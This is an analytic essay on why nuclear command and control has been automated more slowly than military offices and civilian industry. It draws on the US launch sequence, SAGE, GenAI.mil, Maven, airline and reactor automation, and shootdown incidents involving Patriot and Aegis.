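# Why military systems, and nuclear command above all, are automated more slowly than civilian ones

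## What full automation would mean in a nuclear chain of command

Automation means handing work from people to machines, and armed forces have done it since the 1950s, when computers began to process air-defence radar data. Militaries now use artificial intelligence (AI) widely in offices and intelligence analysis, and some of their weapons fire without a person choosing each target. But as far as public evidence shows, a person still makes every decision on the path to a nuclear launch, and the organisations that run this path adopt new software far more slowly than civilian companies do. Explanations for the delay include engineering, the record of false alarms, deterrence theory, law and bureaucratic habit. Weighing them requires knowing what a nuclear chain of command does and where it already uses machines. Most of the open evidence is American, so outsiders can describe only the US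 chain in detail.

### Degrees of human involvement

A system with a *human in the loop* cannot act until a person has chosen or authorised the action. A banking app works this way when it waits for the customer to confirm a transfer. So does an armed drone whose software tracks a vehicle but leaves a crew member to fire the missile. The US Department of Defense adopted a similar definition in 2012. It covers weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

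With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is on the loop, because the car brakes and accelerates by itself and the driver can override it. A warship's close-defence gun in automatic mode works the same way, firing on incoming missiles unless a sailor stops it.

*Full automation* means that a system carries a task from input to action with no person deciding or able to step in. A car's airbag is an everyday example. Some nuclear weapons also contain a fully automated system. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear matters, describes an "active protection system" that senses tampering and damages or destroys the weapon's critical components with no human involved. If that system triggered by mistake, the owner would be left with a broken warhead.

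How much these labels mean depends on how long the supervisor has to intervene. A supervisor with two seconds to notice an error and stop the machine is formally on the loop, but the system is in practice fully automatic.

It also matters whether a machine has taken over a task or a decision. A machine performs a task when it works towards a purpose a person has set, such as encrypting a message or steering a missile. It makes a decision when its output determines whether force is used, or against whom. US nuclear warning has had automated tasks from the start. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces them back to early warning radars that automatically filtered cluttered returns and to 1970s satellites that recognised the infrared signature of a missile's exhaust. The distinction blurs slightly, because a filter that discards a radar return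 as clutter has in effect decided that no commander will see it. But someone still has to decide what to do about the returns that remain.

### Authority, equipment and the always/never rule

*Nuclear command and control* is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons: who decides, on what information, by what procedure. *Nuclear command, control and communications*, or NC3, consists of the sensors, networks, facilities, procedures and people that carry this authority. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls the first the "ways" and the second the "means". (He is a retired US Air Force general.)

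Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count over 250 components in the US system, including satellites, radars, command posts, land lines and the radio terminals aboard bombers and submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives 250 as an outside estimate. The whole system has to keep working during and after an attack. Separate military services added the pieces over decades, each for its own mission, and the United States never designed them as one system.

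Automation can change the means of nuclear command, which are its equipment, or the ways, which are how decisions are made and orders given. A government can replace old radios and put new software in its ground stations without changing who has authority. It could also leave every cable in place and let a program issue the order. People who argue about "AI in NC3" sometimes mean the first change and sometimes the second, and the risks are very different.

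Nuclear command follows the *always/never rule*, which requires that nuclear weapons always work when properly ordered and never go off or leave their launchers otherwise. Specialists call the "always" half positive control and the "never" half negative control. Strengthening one can weaken the other. A lock that stops a rogue officer can also jam when the order is genuine, and a shortcut that speeds a genuine order also speeds a mistaken one.

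The handbook sets numerical limits for part of the "never" requirement. In normal conditions, the chance that a weapon detonates before it receives its enabling and arming signals must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million. These limits apply only to the warhead's hardware. The chance that sensors and people together produce a mistaken order is much harder to quantify.

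### A US launch order from detection to release

A launch order can start in two ways, which the political scientist Peter Feaver describes as the president waking up the military and the military waking up the president. In the first case, the president orders a strike that does not answer an incoming attack. There may be days or weeks to think, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* points out that the president needs no approval from Congress. In the second case, the enemy missile's flight time limits how long the president has to decide. The Congressional Research Service puts that flight time at around 30 minutes for missiles from Russian territory and about half that for missiles from submarines near the US coast. The United States built its procedures around this second case, where speed could matter enough to tempt anyone to automate.

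The sequence begins with infrared satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes detection as almost instantaneous, while Cortino and Murphy write more cautiously of minutes after liftoff. Ground stations process the data and forward it to three command centres: North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs US nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Machines do nearly all of this work. Large ground radars, with a range of about 3,000 miles, could detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started. They matter because they allow *dual phenomenology*, the confirmation of an attack by two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical principles.

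Then someone has to interpret the signals. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides this process into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment, with people doing more of the work at each stage. Sensors do the surveillance, and correlation combines their data with intelligence reports. At the warning stage, staff look at automated displays and speak to the sensor sites to confirm what the displays show. The final assessment of an attack on North America combines the sensor data with the NORAD commander's judgement of whether the data are valid. According to Knight-Boyle, the teams are more likely to alert the president if other intelligence supports the warning, and especially if the country is already in a crisis. All this happens within the first few minutes, quite possibly before any radar has detected the missiles.

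An emergency conference then takes place over secure voice links. Normally, more senior people join as the warning becomes more certain. In a massive surprise attack, Knight-Boyle's interviewees expect the head of Strategic Command or the officer in charge of the Pentagon centre to bring in the president at once. The president may be in a bunker, on an aircraft or in a car, and any adviser may be out of reach. Once the participants begin discussing nuclear options, the Pentagon centre convenes a second, formal meeting called the nuclear decision conference. Equipment connects the participants, but people do everything else, following a script so that they pass on the essential facts and record what the president decides.

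Advisers can offer their views, but the president alone chooses the response and needs nobody's agreement. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide, according to the Congressional Research Service. This is possible only because others did much of the work years earlier. Planners match weapons to targets, lawyers review the results, and Strategic Command keeps the plans current as targets appear and disappear. The resulting "black book" is a short list of strike options that a former White House aide likened to a breakfast menu. The president can also ask for a new option, or do nothing and wait to see whether anything lands. Planners can put together a small new strike fairly quickly, but a large one with hundreds of weapons and new objectives would take longer than the crisis allows.

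To order a nuclear strike, the president has to prove their identity. A military aide always stays close by with the "football", a briefcase that holds the strike options and communications equipment. The president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit", and officers at the other end check it. This procedure confirms who is giving the order, but doesn't check whether the order is wise or the warning behind it is true.

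The Pentagon centre and Strategic Command then turn the decision into an *emergency action message*, a short encrypted text, and send it over several channels at once, including ultra-high-frequency radio, protected satellite links and very-low-frequency radio. Aircraft send the very-low-frequency signal through long trailing antennas, and submarines can receive it without surfacing. People compose and authenticate the message, and machines transmit it. If an attack has destroyed the fixed centres, crews aboard two types of command aircraft can take over. One of these, the E-6B, can also launch land-based Minuteman III missiles itself.

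Missile and submarine crews compare the message with sealed codes they already hold. They cannot launch on their own initiative, because they need a further code that comes from outside with the order. Under the *two-person rule*, at least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Hays adds that the procedures split the necessary knowledge so that nobody knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. After launch, commanders can recall a bomber, but they cannot recall or disable an intercontinental missile in flight.

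The last barriers are in the weapons. A *permissive action link* is an electronic lock that blocks arming or launch until it receives the right code, and most US nuclear weapons depend on one. Hays argues that designers deliberately used these locks to slow the process and leave room for a final human check. Two switches, which the handbook calls stronglinks, come after the locks. One opens only for a signal that represents human intent, and the rules forbid storing that signal in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The other opens without human involvement when sensors register the acceleration and flight path of a real delivery. A machine therefore controls a step towards detonation, but only after people have authorised the use of the weapon and launched it.

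If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, radar confirms the attack at minute ten and the president uses the full ten minutes after that, about ten minutes remain for authentication, transmission, the crews' checks and the launch itself. If the missile is fired from a submarine offshore, the whole sequence has to fit into about 15 minutes, so either the president decides with less information or the decision comes too late to launch the missiles under attack. Much of the case for automation rests on this shortage of time, as does much of the case against letting time pressure determine the decision.

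### How much speed is worth

This arithmetic applies only to a country that wants to fire before it is hit. *Launch on warning* means ordering retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads land. The option is attractive because silo-based missiles and command posts are fixed targets, and an attack might destroy them or cut them off before anyone could use them. The United States keeps the option open and deliberately does not say whether it would use it. (Hays reserves "launch under attack" for retaliation after the first detonations, whereas the Congressional Research Service uses the phrase for a launch before most warheads land.) Critics want to give up prompt launch because the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and a president without that option would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president is free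 to wait anyway, that no adviser would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. Under launch on warning, each minute saved in processing could give the president more time to decide or allow an earlier launch. Which of these happens depends on the people involved, and that is one reason experts disagree about whether faster software would make a crisis safer.

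*Second-strike forces* are nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate afterwards. The main American ones are submarines, which an enemy cannot easily find, and bombers can join them if they leave their bases in time. A government that trusts these forces has much less need for speed, because it can absorb a strike, establish what happened and respond hours later. This trust could weaken because submarines are hard to reach by radio in wartime, and the government must still be able to send the order after an attack. That is why the United States keeps a command aircraft ready to take off within minutes. Shanahan also worries that if an adversary could use AI to track submarines and mobile launchers reliably, a country might doubt its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to fire first. Automation elsewhere could therefore raise the value of speed in nuclear command, even for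 a state that does not want to automate anything.

### Other nuclear states

The American arrangement, in which one elected person decides alone with a formal conference around them, is not universal. In Britain the prime minister decides, and also writes "letters of last resort" telling the captains of the country's missile submarines what to do if all communications are lost. The captains would then carry out a decision that a person made in advance, with no live link to that person. Hays finds no public evidence of comparable letters on American submarines. In France the president decides. India and Pakistan each have a command authority under the prime minister. Russia told a treaty conference in 2026 that its highest political and military leadership keeps strict oversight, although it also inherited Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for retaliation. China officially rules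 out using nuclear weapons first, which in principle leaves its leaders to decide only about retaliation. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* describes the Chinese system as much simpler than the American one and less burdened by old equipment, and finds North Korea's hard to assess at all.

All of these governments except North Korea's have promised in some form to keep humans in control, or have at least endorsed the principle. Outsiders can check very little of this. Even the United States, the most open of them, classifies the president's guidance on nuclear use and publishes no details of how its modern permissive action links work. Accounts of the launch sequence rely on interviews with former officials and on incomplete handbooks, so the times and order of events above are approximate.

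### Which steps software could take over

Machines already detect launches and carry messages, and several of the human steps look technically easy to automate. Checking the president's code means comparing two strings of characters, as does much of a missile crew's work with an emergency action message. A receiver wired to the launch circuit could do both. A person has to give the intent signal because a design rule requires it. Two programs could even replace the two people in the two-person rule, but two copies of the same program would tend to make the same mistake at the same moment, and the rule relies on each person catching the other's mistakes.

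The president's choice is a less obvious candidate for automation, but if planners have already listed the responses in the black book, a program could in principle match the type of attack to an entry. The president would then lose the freedom to reject the whole list or to wait. Assessment seems technically the hardest step to hand over, because software would have to recognise a nuclear missile attack on a nuclear-armed state, which has never happened, and tell it apart from everything that resembles one.

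So lack of technology can explain only part of the delay, probably the smaller part. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though he expected AI to reach NC3 over the following decade. Several of these steps would be simple to automate, yet governments have kept people in nearly all of them. Why have they done so, and which steps could they safely hand to software?

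## How the pace differs between military offices, nuclear command and civilian industry

In the 1950s the US military automated earlier than almost any civilian industry, to defend the country against nuclear attack. Today automation is uneven in both the military and civilian industry. Probably more than half of US defence staff have tried generative AI (software that writes text or code on request), but a system that carries nuclear launch orders stored its data on floppy disks until 2019. In civilian industry, software companies let AI write code, while some air traffic controllers track flights on paper strips.

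### SAGE, when the military led

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, US air defence relied on radars from the Second World War, and a bomber could fly low enough to pass under their beams. Placing radars closer together would close the gaps, but staff working by hand could not combine reports from so many stations in time. The Air Force therefore turned to the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network of radars, telephone lines and computers. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Lincoln Laboratory to design it. The laboratory recounts that computer manufacturers dismissed the physicist George Valley as a crackpot when he asked for a machine that could process radar data as they arrived. The first centre began work in New Jersey in July 1958. By 1963 the network had 24 direction centres, each running the air defence of one region, and three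 higher-level combat centres.

Everett, Zraket and Bennington, engineers on the project, explained in their paper *Sage* (about 1957) that the radars sent their readings as digital pulses over telephone lines to the nearest direction centre. The computer there plotted all the positions on a common map, tracked each aircraft, predicted where an interceptor could meet it and sent guidance to interceptors and missiles. If an aircraft left the region, the computer passed its track to the next centre. Each routine ran at least once a minute, and many ran every few seconds. Every centre had two identical computers so that it could work around the clock, and according to Lincoln Laboratory, both were down at once for maintenance for less than four hours a year.

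Even so, more than a hundred Air Force personnel worked in each centre. They telephoned information to places with no direct link to the computer and could recognise certain patterns faster than it could. Most importantly, they judged what an aircraft was and decided which weapons to commit against it. As part of this work, an operator pointed a light gun at an aircraft on the screen to give it an identification number, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. The computer performed tasks while people made the decisions, much as in US nuclear warning today. Everett and colleagues justified this arrangement on the grounds that people did these jobs better than the machines of the 1950s. That reason stops applying once machines become good enough, unlike a rule that a person must decide however good the machine is.

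According to McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE 1951-1958*, a declassified official history, industry was only beginning to automate when the Air Force took up the idea. The doubts he records were mainly about money and timing. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, considered a defence that stopped a quarter of attacking bombers highly capable, and he preferred to spend money on America's own bombers. General Benjamin Chidlaw, who ran air defence, thought the automated system was too far off and wanted an improved version of a British display system that could be ready in 1955. Opposition within the Eisenhower administration apparently dissolved after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, and the alarmed government paid for a machine that no company had any reason to build for itself.

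Civilian computing inherited much of the result. The engineers needed a dependable computer memory and developed one from tiny magnetic rings. After they fitted it to their experimental computer in 1953, the average time between memory failures rose from two hours to two weeks. The first non-military computer with this kind of memory went on sale in 1955, and virtually all computers used it until 1974. IBM, which built the SAGE computers, earned 80% of its computing revenue from the project between 1952 and 1955, and the work led to Sabre, an automated airline reservation system. SAGE also contributed to civilian air traffic control, according to FAS's *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE)*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists. (IBM and Lincoln Laboratory are telling their own histories here, but they agree on the main points.)

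By the time SAGE was complete in 1963, the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles, but the government kept it running until January 1984, a decade after other computers had replaced magnetic rings with semiconductor memory. SAGE was ahead of civilian industry in 1958 and badly outdated when it closed, so the military's early start did not keep it from falling behind.

### Chatbots in offices and Maven in headquarters

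The Department of Defense came late to generative AI and then adopted it quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Parts of the armed forces experimented with chatbots of their own after that, but the department only opened a platform for its whole workforce, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. The announcement, CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), offered staff a version of Google's Gemini. (CDAO is the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and "War Department" is a name the department has also used since September 2025.)

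GenAI.mil had more than a million users within two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. It had over 1.6 million in the first six months (CDAO, 2026). At the start of September 2026, when versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the platform, Fortune (2026) reported the department's latest count as 1.7 million, in a workforce of 3 million.

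These figures seem to count everyone who has used the platform at least once, so they are weak evidence of daily use. CDAO counts contractors as users, but the workforce figure probably excludes them, which would overstate the share. Growth also slowed, from about half a million new users a month at first to probably fewer than 100,000 a month over the summer. Some people may have logged in because their boss told them to. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's instruction that every member of the department should log in and work AI into their routine immediately. The platform handles unclassified work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration, and someone who asks it to draft a memo can read the draft before sending it.

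The Maven Smart System, which is closer to the fighting, processes imagery, video and other data to help headquarters find targets and plan operations. Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*, from around 2025, put the number of users at about 20,000. By September 2026 every US combatant command used it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and it had replaced between six and ten older systems. Commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now receive them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. Maven helped US forces strike thousands of targets in the first days of the war with Iran. The combatant commands include Strategic Command, but using an intelligence tool in its headquarters is different from putting software in the nuclear launch chain.

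Officials have been speeding up the adoption of Maven. A March 2026 memorandum told them to make it a program of record, or formal acquisition programme, by the end of that fiscal year, as DefenseScoop reported in *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The U.S. Army (2026) quoted the head of its Maven training plan as saying that the system was reaching units so fast that training had to catch up. Maven supports decisions by presenting targets and options, and as far as public accounts show, people authorise the strikes.

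### Old equipment in nuclear command

In its 2016 report *Information Technology*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed some of the oldest computer systems in the US government. One was the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), which sends emergency action messages from nuclear command centres to forces in the field. It ran on an IBM computer from the 1970s and used 8-inch floppy disks.

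The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage in June 2019, as Insinna reported in *The US nuclear forces’ Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system...* Technicians went on repairing the other electronics by hand, sometimes spending hours at a microscope to replace a copper wire on a circuit board that the owner of a newer system would have thrown away. The commander of the unit responsible saw an advantage in the system's age, because nobody can hack a machine that has no internet address. (That rules out one route of attack, but not a dishonest insider or a tampered spare part.)

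The famous floppy disks are weak evidence that nuclear command is uniquely backward. The Treasury's main taxpayer files were even older in GAO's list, at about 56 years against 53 for SACCS, and the Treasury had no firm date for replacing them. The Air Force had a date for new storage but missed it by nearly two years. The ages are slightly misleading because agencies reported the age of the whole system, and individual parts could be newer. Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye* dates full operation of SACCS to January 1968, and the system's IBM computer came later still. Meanwhile, according to Insinna, young Air Force programmers were constantly updating the software that missile crews see. Because the disks only stored data, replacing them did not change who makes decisions.

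Still, much of the equipment is old. General John Hyten, when he led Strategic Command, told Congress that nuclear command was "robust, resilient, and ancient", with parts from the 1960s, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Some of it has since improved. According to the Congressional Research Service, the military began launching hardened communications satellites in 2010 to replace an older constellation, and now has a full set. By February 2024 most of the matching terminals for command posts were in place, and the Space Force is developing the next satellites.

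Bigger changes are due in the early 2030s, when the Air Force expects the first of its new command aircraft, which are converted Boeing 747-8s. At about the same time, the Sentinel missile will bring new launch systems and command equipment to the land-based force, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026). The Cipher Brief puts the cost of renewing NC3 from 2025 to 2034 at about $154 billion, much of it to replace 1980s technology with digital systems.

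Scharre and Depp (2026), researchers who had written about AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, judged in June that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They saw some progress, for instance in using AI to protect NC3 against cyberattack, but the department was focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office work. They are informed outsiders, and classified work could be further along than they can see.

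### Civilian firms, fast and slow

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American firms used AI in early May 2026. The share was 39.7% in the information sector (which includes software publishers), 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. The survey counts a firm if it used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Before November 2025, the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services, so the newer figures are not comparable with the older ones.

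The share of firms using AI is hard to compare with a count of defence staff, because most firms are tiny and the Department of Defense is enormous. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) provides a closer comparison from a November 2025 survey of individuals, in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work. Very large firms are also a fairer benchmark than the average firm. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that between 50% and 60% of very large firms in the information, professional services and finance sectors used AI. But a firm counts as a user even if only its sales team has a chatbot, and 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three functions or fewer.

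| Field | Extent of use | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence offices | Over 1.6 million people have used GenAI.mil; 1.7 million by September | June and September 2026 | CDAO; Fortune |
| US military intelligence and planning | All combatant commands use Maven | September 2026 | Defense One |
| US nuclear command: AI | Low priority; some work on cybersecurity | June 2026 | Scharre and Depp |
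| US nuclear command: equipment | Floppy disks give way to solid-state storage in SACCS | June 2019 | Insinna |
| US workers | About 41% use generative AI for work | November 2025 | Allen |
| US firms | 19.8% use AI; 39.7% in the information sector | May 2026 | Census Bureau |

The department no longer appears to lag in office work. Its 1.7 million users are around 57% of its workforce, although that figure counts anyone who has ever logged in and dates from almost a year after the survey of workers. The comparison would look different against civilian industries where a software failure can kill people.

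Airliners, the best-known example, have made automatic landings on passenger flights since the 1960s, and autopilots do most of the flying in cruise. But US rules still require at least two pilots on a large airliner. In 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded that research had not shown that having one pilot at the controls during cruise is as safe as having two.

Air traffic control has automated even more slowly, although it inherited technology from SAGE. Software tracks aircraft and warns a controller if two are on converging paths, but the controller decides what to do and usually tells the pilots by radio. In June 2025, six years after the nuclear messaging system stopped using floppy disks, the acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration promised Congress a new air traffic control system without floppy disks or paper strips.

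Most American nuclear reactors started up in the 1970s and 1980s with analogue controls, which their owners have replaced slowly. In 2011 the Oconee plant in South Carolina became the first in the country to fit a reactor with a fully digital protection system. Federal rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running. In 2024 the Diablo Canyon plant in California began installing a generative AI tool that helps staff search technical documents but doesn't control the reactor. Like the Pentagon, the nuclear power industry has adopted chatbots for office work while changing its control rooms very little.

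Yet reactors also contain one of the oldest kinds of automatic safety equipment. If pressure or temperature goes outside its limits, the protection system shuts down the reactor without waiting for an operator. Engineers were willing to automate this step because an unnecessary shutdown only loses the owner some electricity sales, while a missed one could melt the core. The system that disables a nuclear weapon when it senses tampering is also automatic because acting by mistake does less harm than failing to act.

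Driverless taxis fall in between. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has carried members of the public in Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat since 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. A mistake can kill a passenger or a pedestrian, but a crash is local, a car that can't handle a situation can usually pull over, and a regulator can take the whole fleet off the road. California did this to a competitor, Cruise, in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service the following year, but Waymo kept operating. Companies can try automation earlier when their industry can survive the accidents.

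### Military against civilian, or the cost of error

The main difference in pace is arguably between military and civilian work. The public had a general chatbot three years before the department offered one to its whole workforce. In September 2026 the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a conference that software could still take 18 months to get from a first announcement to permission to run on its networks, Defense One reported. Military networks carry secrets, and an enemy may be trying to feed them false information. Commercial pressure is also weaker, because an air force does not lose customers to faster rivals as a company does, and may not learn that it was slow until there is a war.

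These obstacles explain a delay of a few years across the department, but they explain the differences inside it less well. GenAI.mil reached a million people in two months while nuclear command has automated more slowly, even though both belong to the same department and the same secretary is telling everyone to use AI. SAGE also counts against this explanation, because the Air Force of the 1950s had secrets, enemies and a bureaucracy and still automated before most of industry.

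The alternative explanation is that people automate slowly where a mistake would do great damage and be impossible to undo. An office worker can correct a bad memo. A taxi can pull over and a reactor can shut down, but an airliner cannot stop in mid-air, and commanders cannot recall a ballistic missile. On this view, the pace of automation depends on whether a system has a safe state to fall back on and how much damage one error can do before the system reaches it.

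The pace also depends on whether an industry can learn from its failures. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed after automatic software, responding to a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. US regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Boeing changed the software. Nobody can plan to improve a nuclear launch system this way, because a failure could kill the people who would have to fix it.

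Maven fits this pattern less well. A strike on the wrong building kills people and cannot be undone, yet the department has pushed Maven into use very quickly. This may be partly because officials count on the person who authorises the strike to catch the software's errors. It may also be because the victims of a mistaken air strike have no say in what software the Pentagon uses, whereas passengers can refuse to board an airliner they don't trust. And in a war the benefit of speed is obvious, as it was to the government that paid for SAGE. So the pace seems to depend on how bad the adopter thinks an error would be, weighed against what it expects to gain.

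The table supports the second reading more than the first, because its widest contrast is between two parts of one department. But the table alone is not conclusive. Nuclear command is military and is also where an error would have the worst consequences, so it would be slow under either reading. Civilian cockpits, control towers and reactor control rooms are better evidence, because they are automated nearly as slowly. If military status were the main cause, those industries would automate about as fast as software companies, and they don't. Military status probably adds some years of delay, as the late arrival of chatbots in military offices suggests.

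Some weapons seem to contradict this. The automatic guns on warships can open fire within seconds, and nobody can call back a shell.

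## Weapons that engage without a person choosing each target

Navies have let software fire guns since about 1980, even though shells, like ballistic missiles, cannot be recalled once fired. So irreversibility alone does not explain why people still make every nuclear launch decision. The weapons that armed forces have automated, and the accidents involving them, are better evidence of what a government needs before it lets a machine open fire.

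### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx defends a warship against missiles that have got past its other defences. It has a 20 mm gun, two radars and a computer on a single mount. The search radar measures the range, speed and direction of each object it detects. The computer then checks whether the object is coming closer, whether its speed is within set limits, and whether its path could reach the ship. It does not check what the object is or who owns it. If the object meets all three conditions, the gun turns and fires up to 75 rounds a second, while the second radar tracks both the target and the shells so that the computer can correct the aim.

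A missile flying just below the speed of sound crosses the effective range of the Phalanx gun, about a mile, in around five seconds. A sailor at the control panel can order the gun to hold fire, but has no time to think about each target. The captain makes the important decision earlier, when choosing whether to switch the gun to automatic. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile.

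Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, has a harder task because it covers a much larger area, often with airliners and friendly aircraft in it. Its radar can track more than a hundred objects at once. The crew write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, that combine an object's speed, height, heading, distance and reply to an identification signal. A rule can be narrow, for instance covering only fast, low objects coming from a hostile coast. When an object matches a rule, the system may alert an operator, prepare a shot for approval or, in its most automatic mode, launch an interceptor unless someone stops it. Operators can cancel an engagement, and turning a key blocks all launches.

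Patriot does similar work on land. Its computer sorts the objects its radar tracks into aircraft, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and missiles that home in on radars, mainly by how they fly. It also sends aircraft a coded radio query that friendly ones should answer. Crews normally authorise each shot at an aircraft, but they can select an automatic mode against ballistic missiles. In that mode, unless an operator intervenes, Patriot fires at anything it predicts will land in the defended area.

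With all three systems, people write the rules for firing and decide when to switch the system on, but they do not judge each shot. This works well if they have foreseen what will fly past when they write the rules.

### Shootdowns in 1988 and 2003

In February 1991 the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to decoy an Iraqi missile. The gun apparently locked on to the cloud, and four rounds hit the Missouri, killing no one.

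On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad because they weren't limited to the types Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked some of the identification codes and had poor communications with units that could have corrected the mistake. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the board noted that the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

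Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed an American pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. By later accounts, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because nearby radars were interfering with each other. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without meaning to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired at the false track as soon as the launchers were ready, and the missiles hit White's F/A-18.

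The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that Patriot had successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles during the campaign. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. At that ratio, even a small rate of misclassification endangers friendly crews. The board blamed poor identification equipment, weak links between units and largely automatic operation, and it recommended giving operators more control.

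People formally had control in both cases, but in the Tornado's case they accepted a wrong classification, and in White's they did not realise what their order would set off. Later experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, fit this pattern.

The opposite happened in 1988. On 3 July the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Aegis correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed along a civilian route and sent a civilian identification code, but the crew came to believe it was an F-14 fighter. One operator associated it with a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the airport, and others reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain fired two missiles, killing all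 290 people on the airliner.

The Navy's investigation found that the equipment had worked as designed. It suggested that stress had played a large part, as had the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain decided to shoot less than four minutes after he first regarded the aircraft as a possible threat. The displays also made the job harder, because the large screens in front of the senior officers left out altitude and someone had to read it off a smaller one.

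So adding a person does not necessarily make a weapon safe. The Vincennes crew had correct data and more time than the Patriot crew, but killed far more people. Newer equipment has not ended this sort of mistake. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both of the jet's crew members survived.

Failing to shoot can kill people too. In January 2024 an attack drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. A friendly drone was returning to the base at the same time, and no defender fired an interceptor (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). A commander who makes a defence slower and more careful accepts some risk of this kind.

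### Drones in Ukraine

By September 2026 drones accounted for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Pilots steer most of the small ones through a video link. The video often fails in the last few hundred metres, because jammers near the target drown out the signal and hills and buildings block it as the drone descends.

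Some drones carry a small computer for this last stretch. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks its shape between video frames and steers towards it even if the signal is lost. A person has still chosen the target, so the drone is much less autonomous than Phalanx in automatic mode. But once the signal is lost, nobody can call off the attack if the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance.

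Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reported in March 2025 that about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, or around 0.5%, were AI-assisted. The share probably rose afterwards. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year, enough for fewer than 1% of the roughly 4.5 million drones Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. These figures leave out kits that military units bought for themselves.

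Bondar wrote that self-guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. That would let a unit send one or two drones where it used to need eight or nine. The estimate did not come from a controlled trial, and units may save self-guided drones for easier targets, so the true gain could be smaller. Tracking software can also lose a target behind smoke or trees, or start following something that looks similar. Developers have tested drones that search for targets without a pilot, but there is little public evidence that armies use them routinely.

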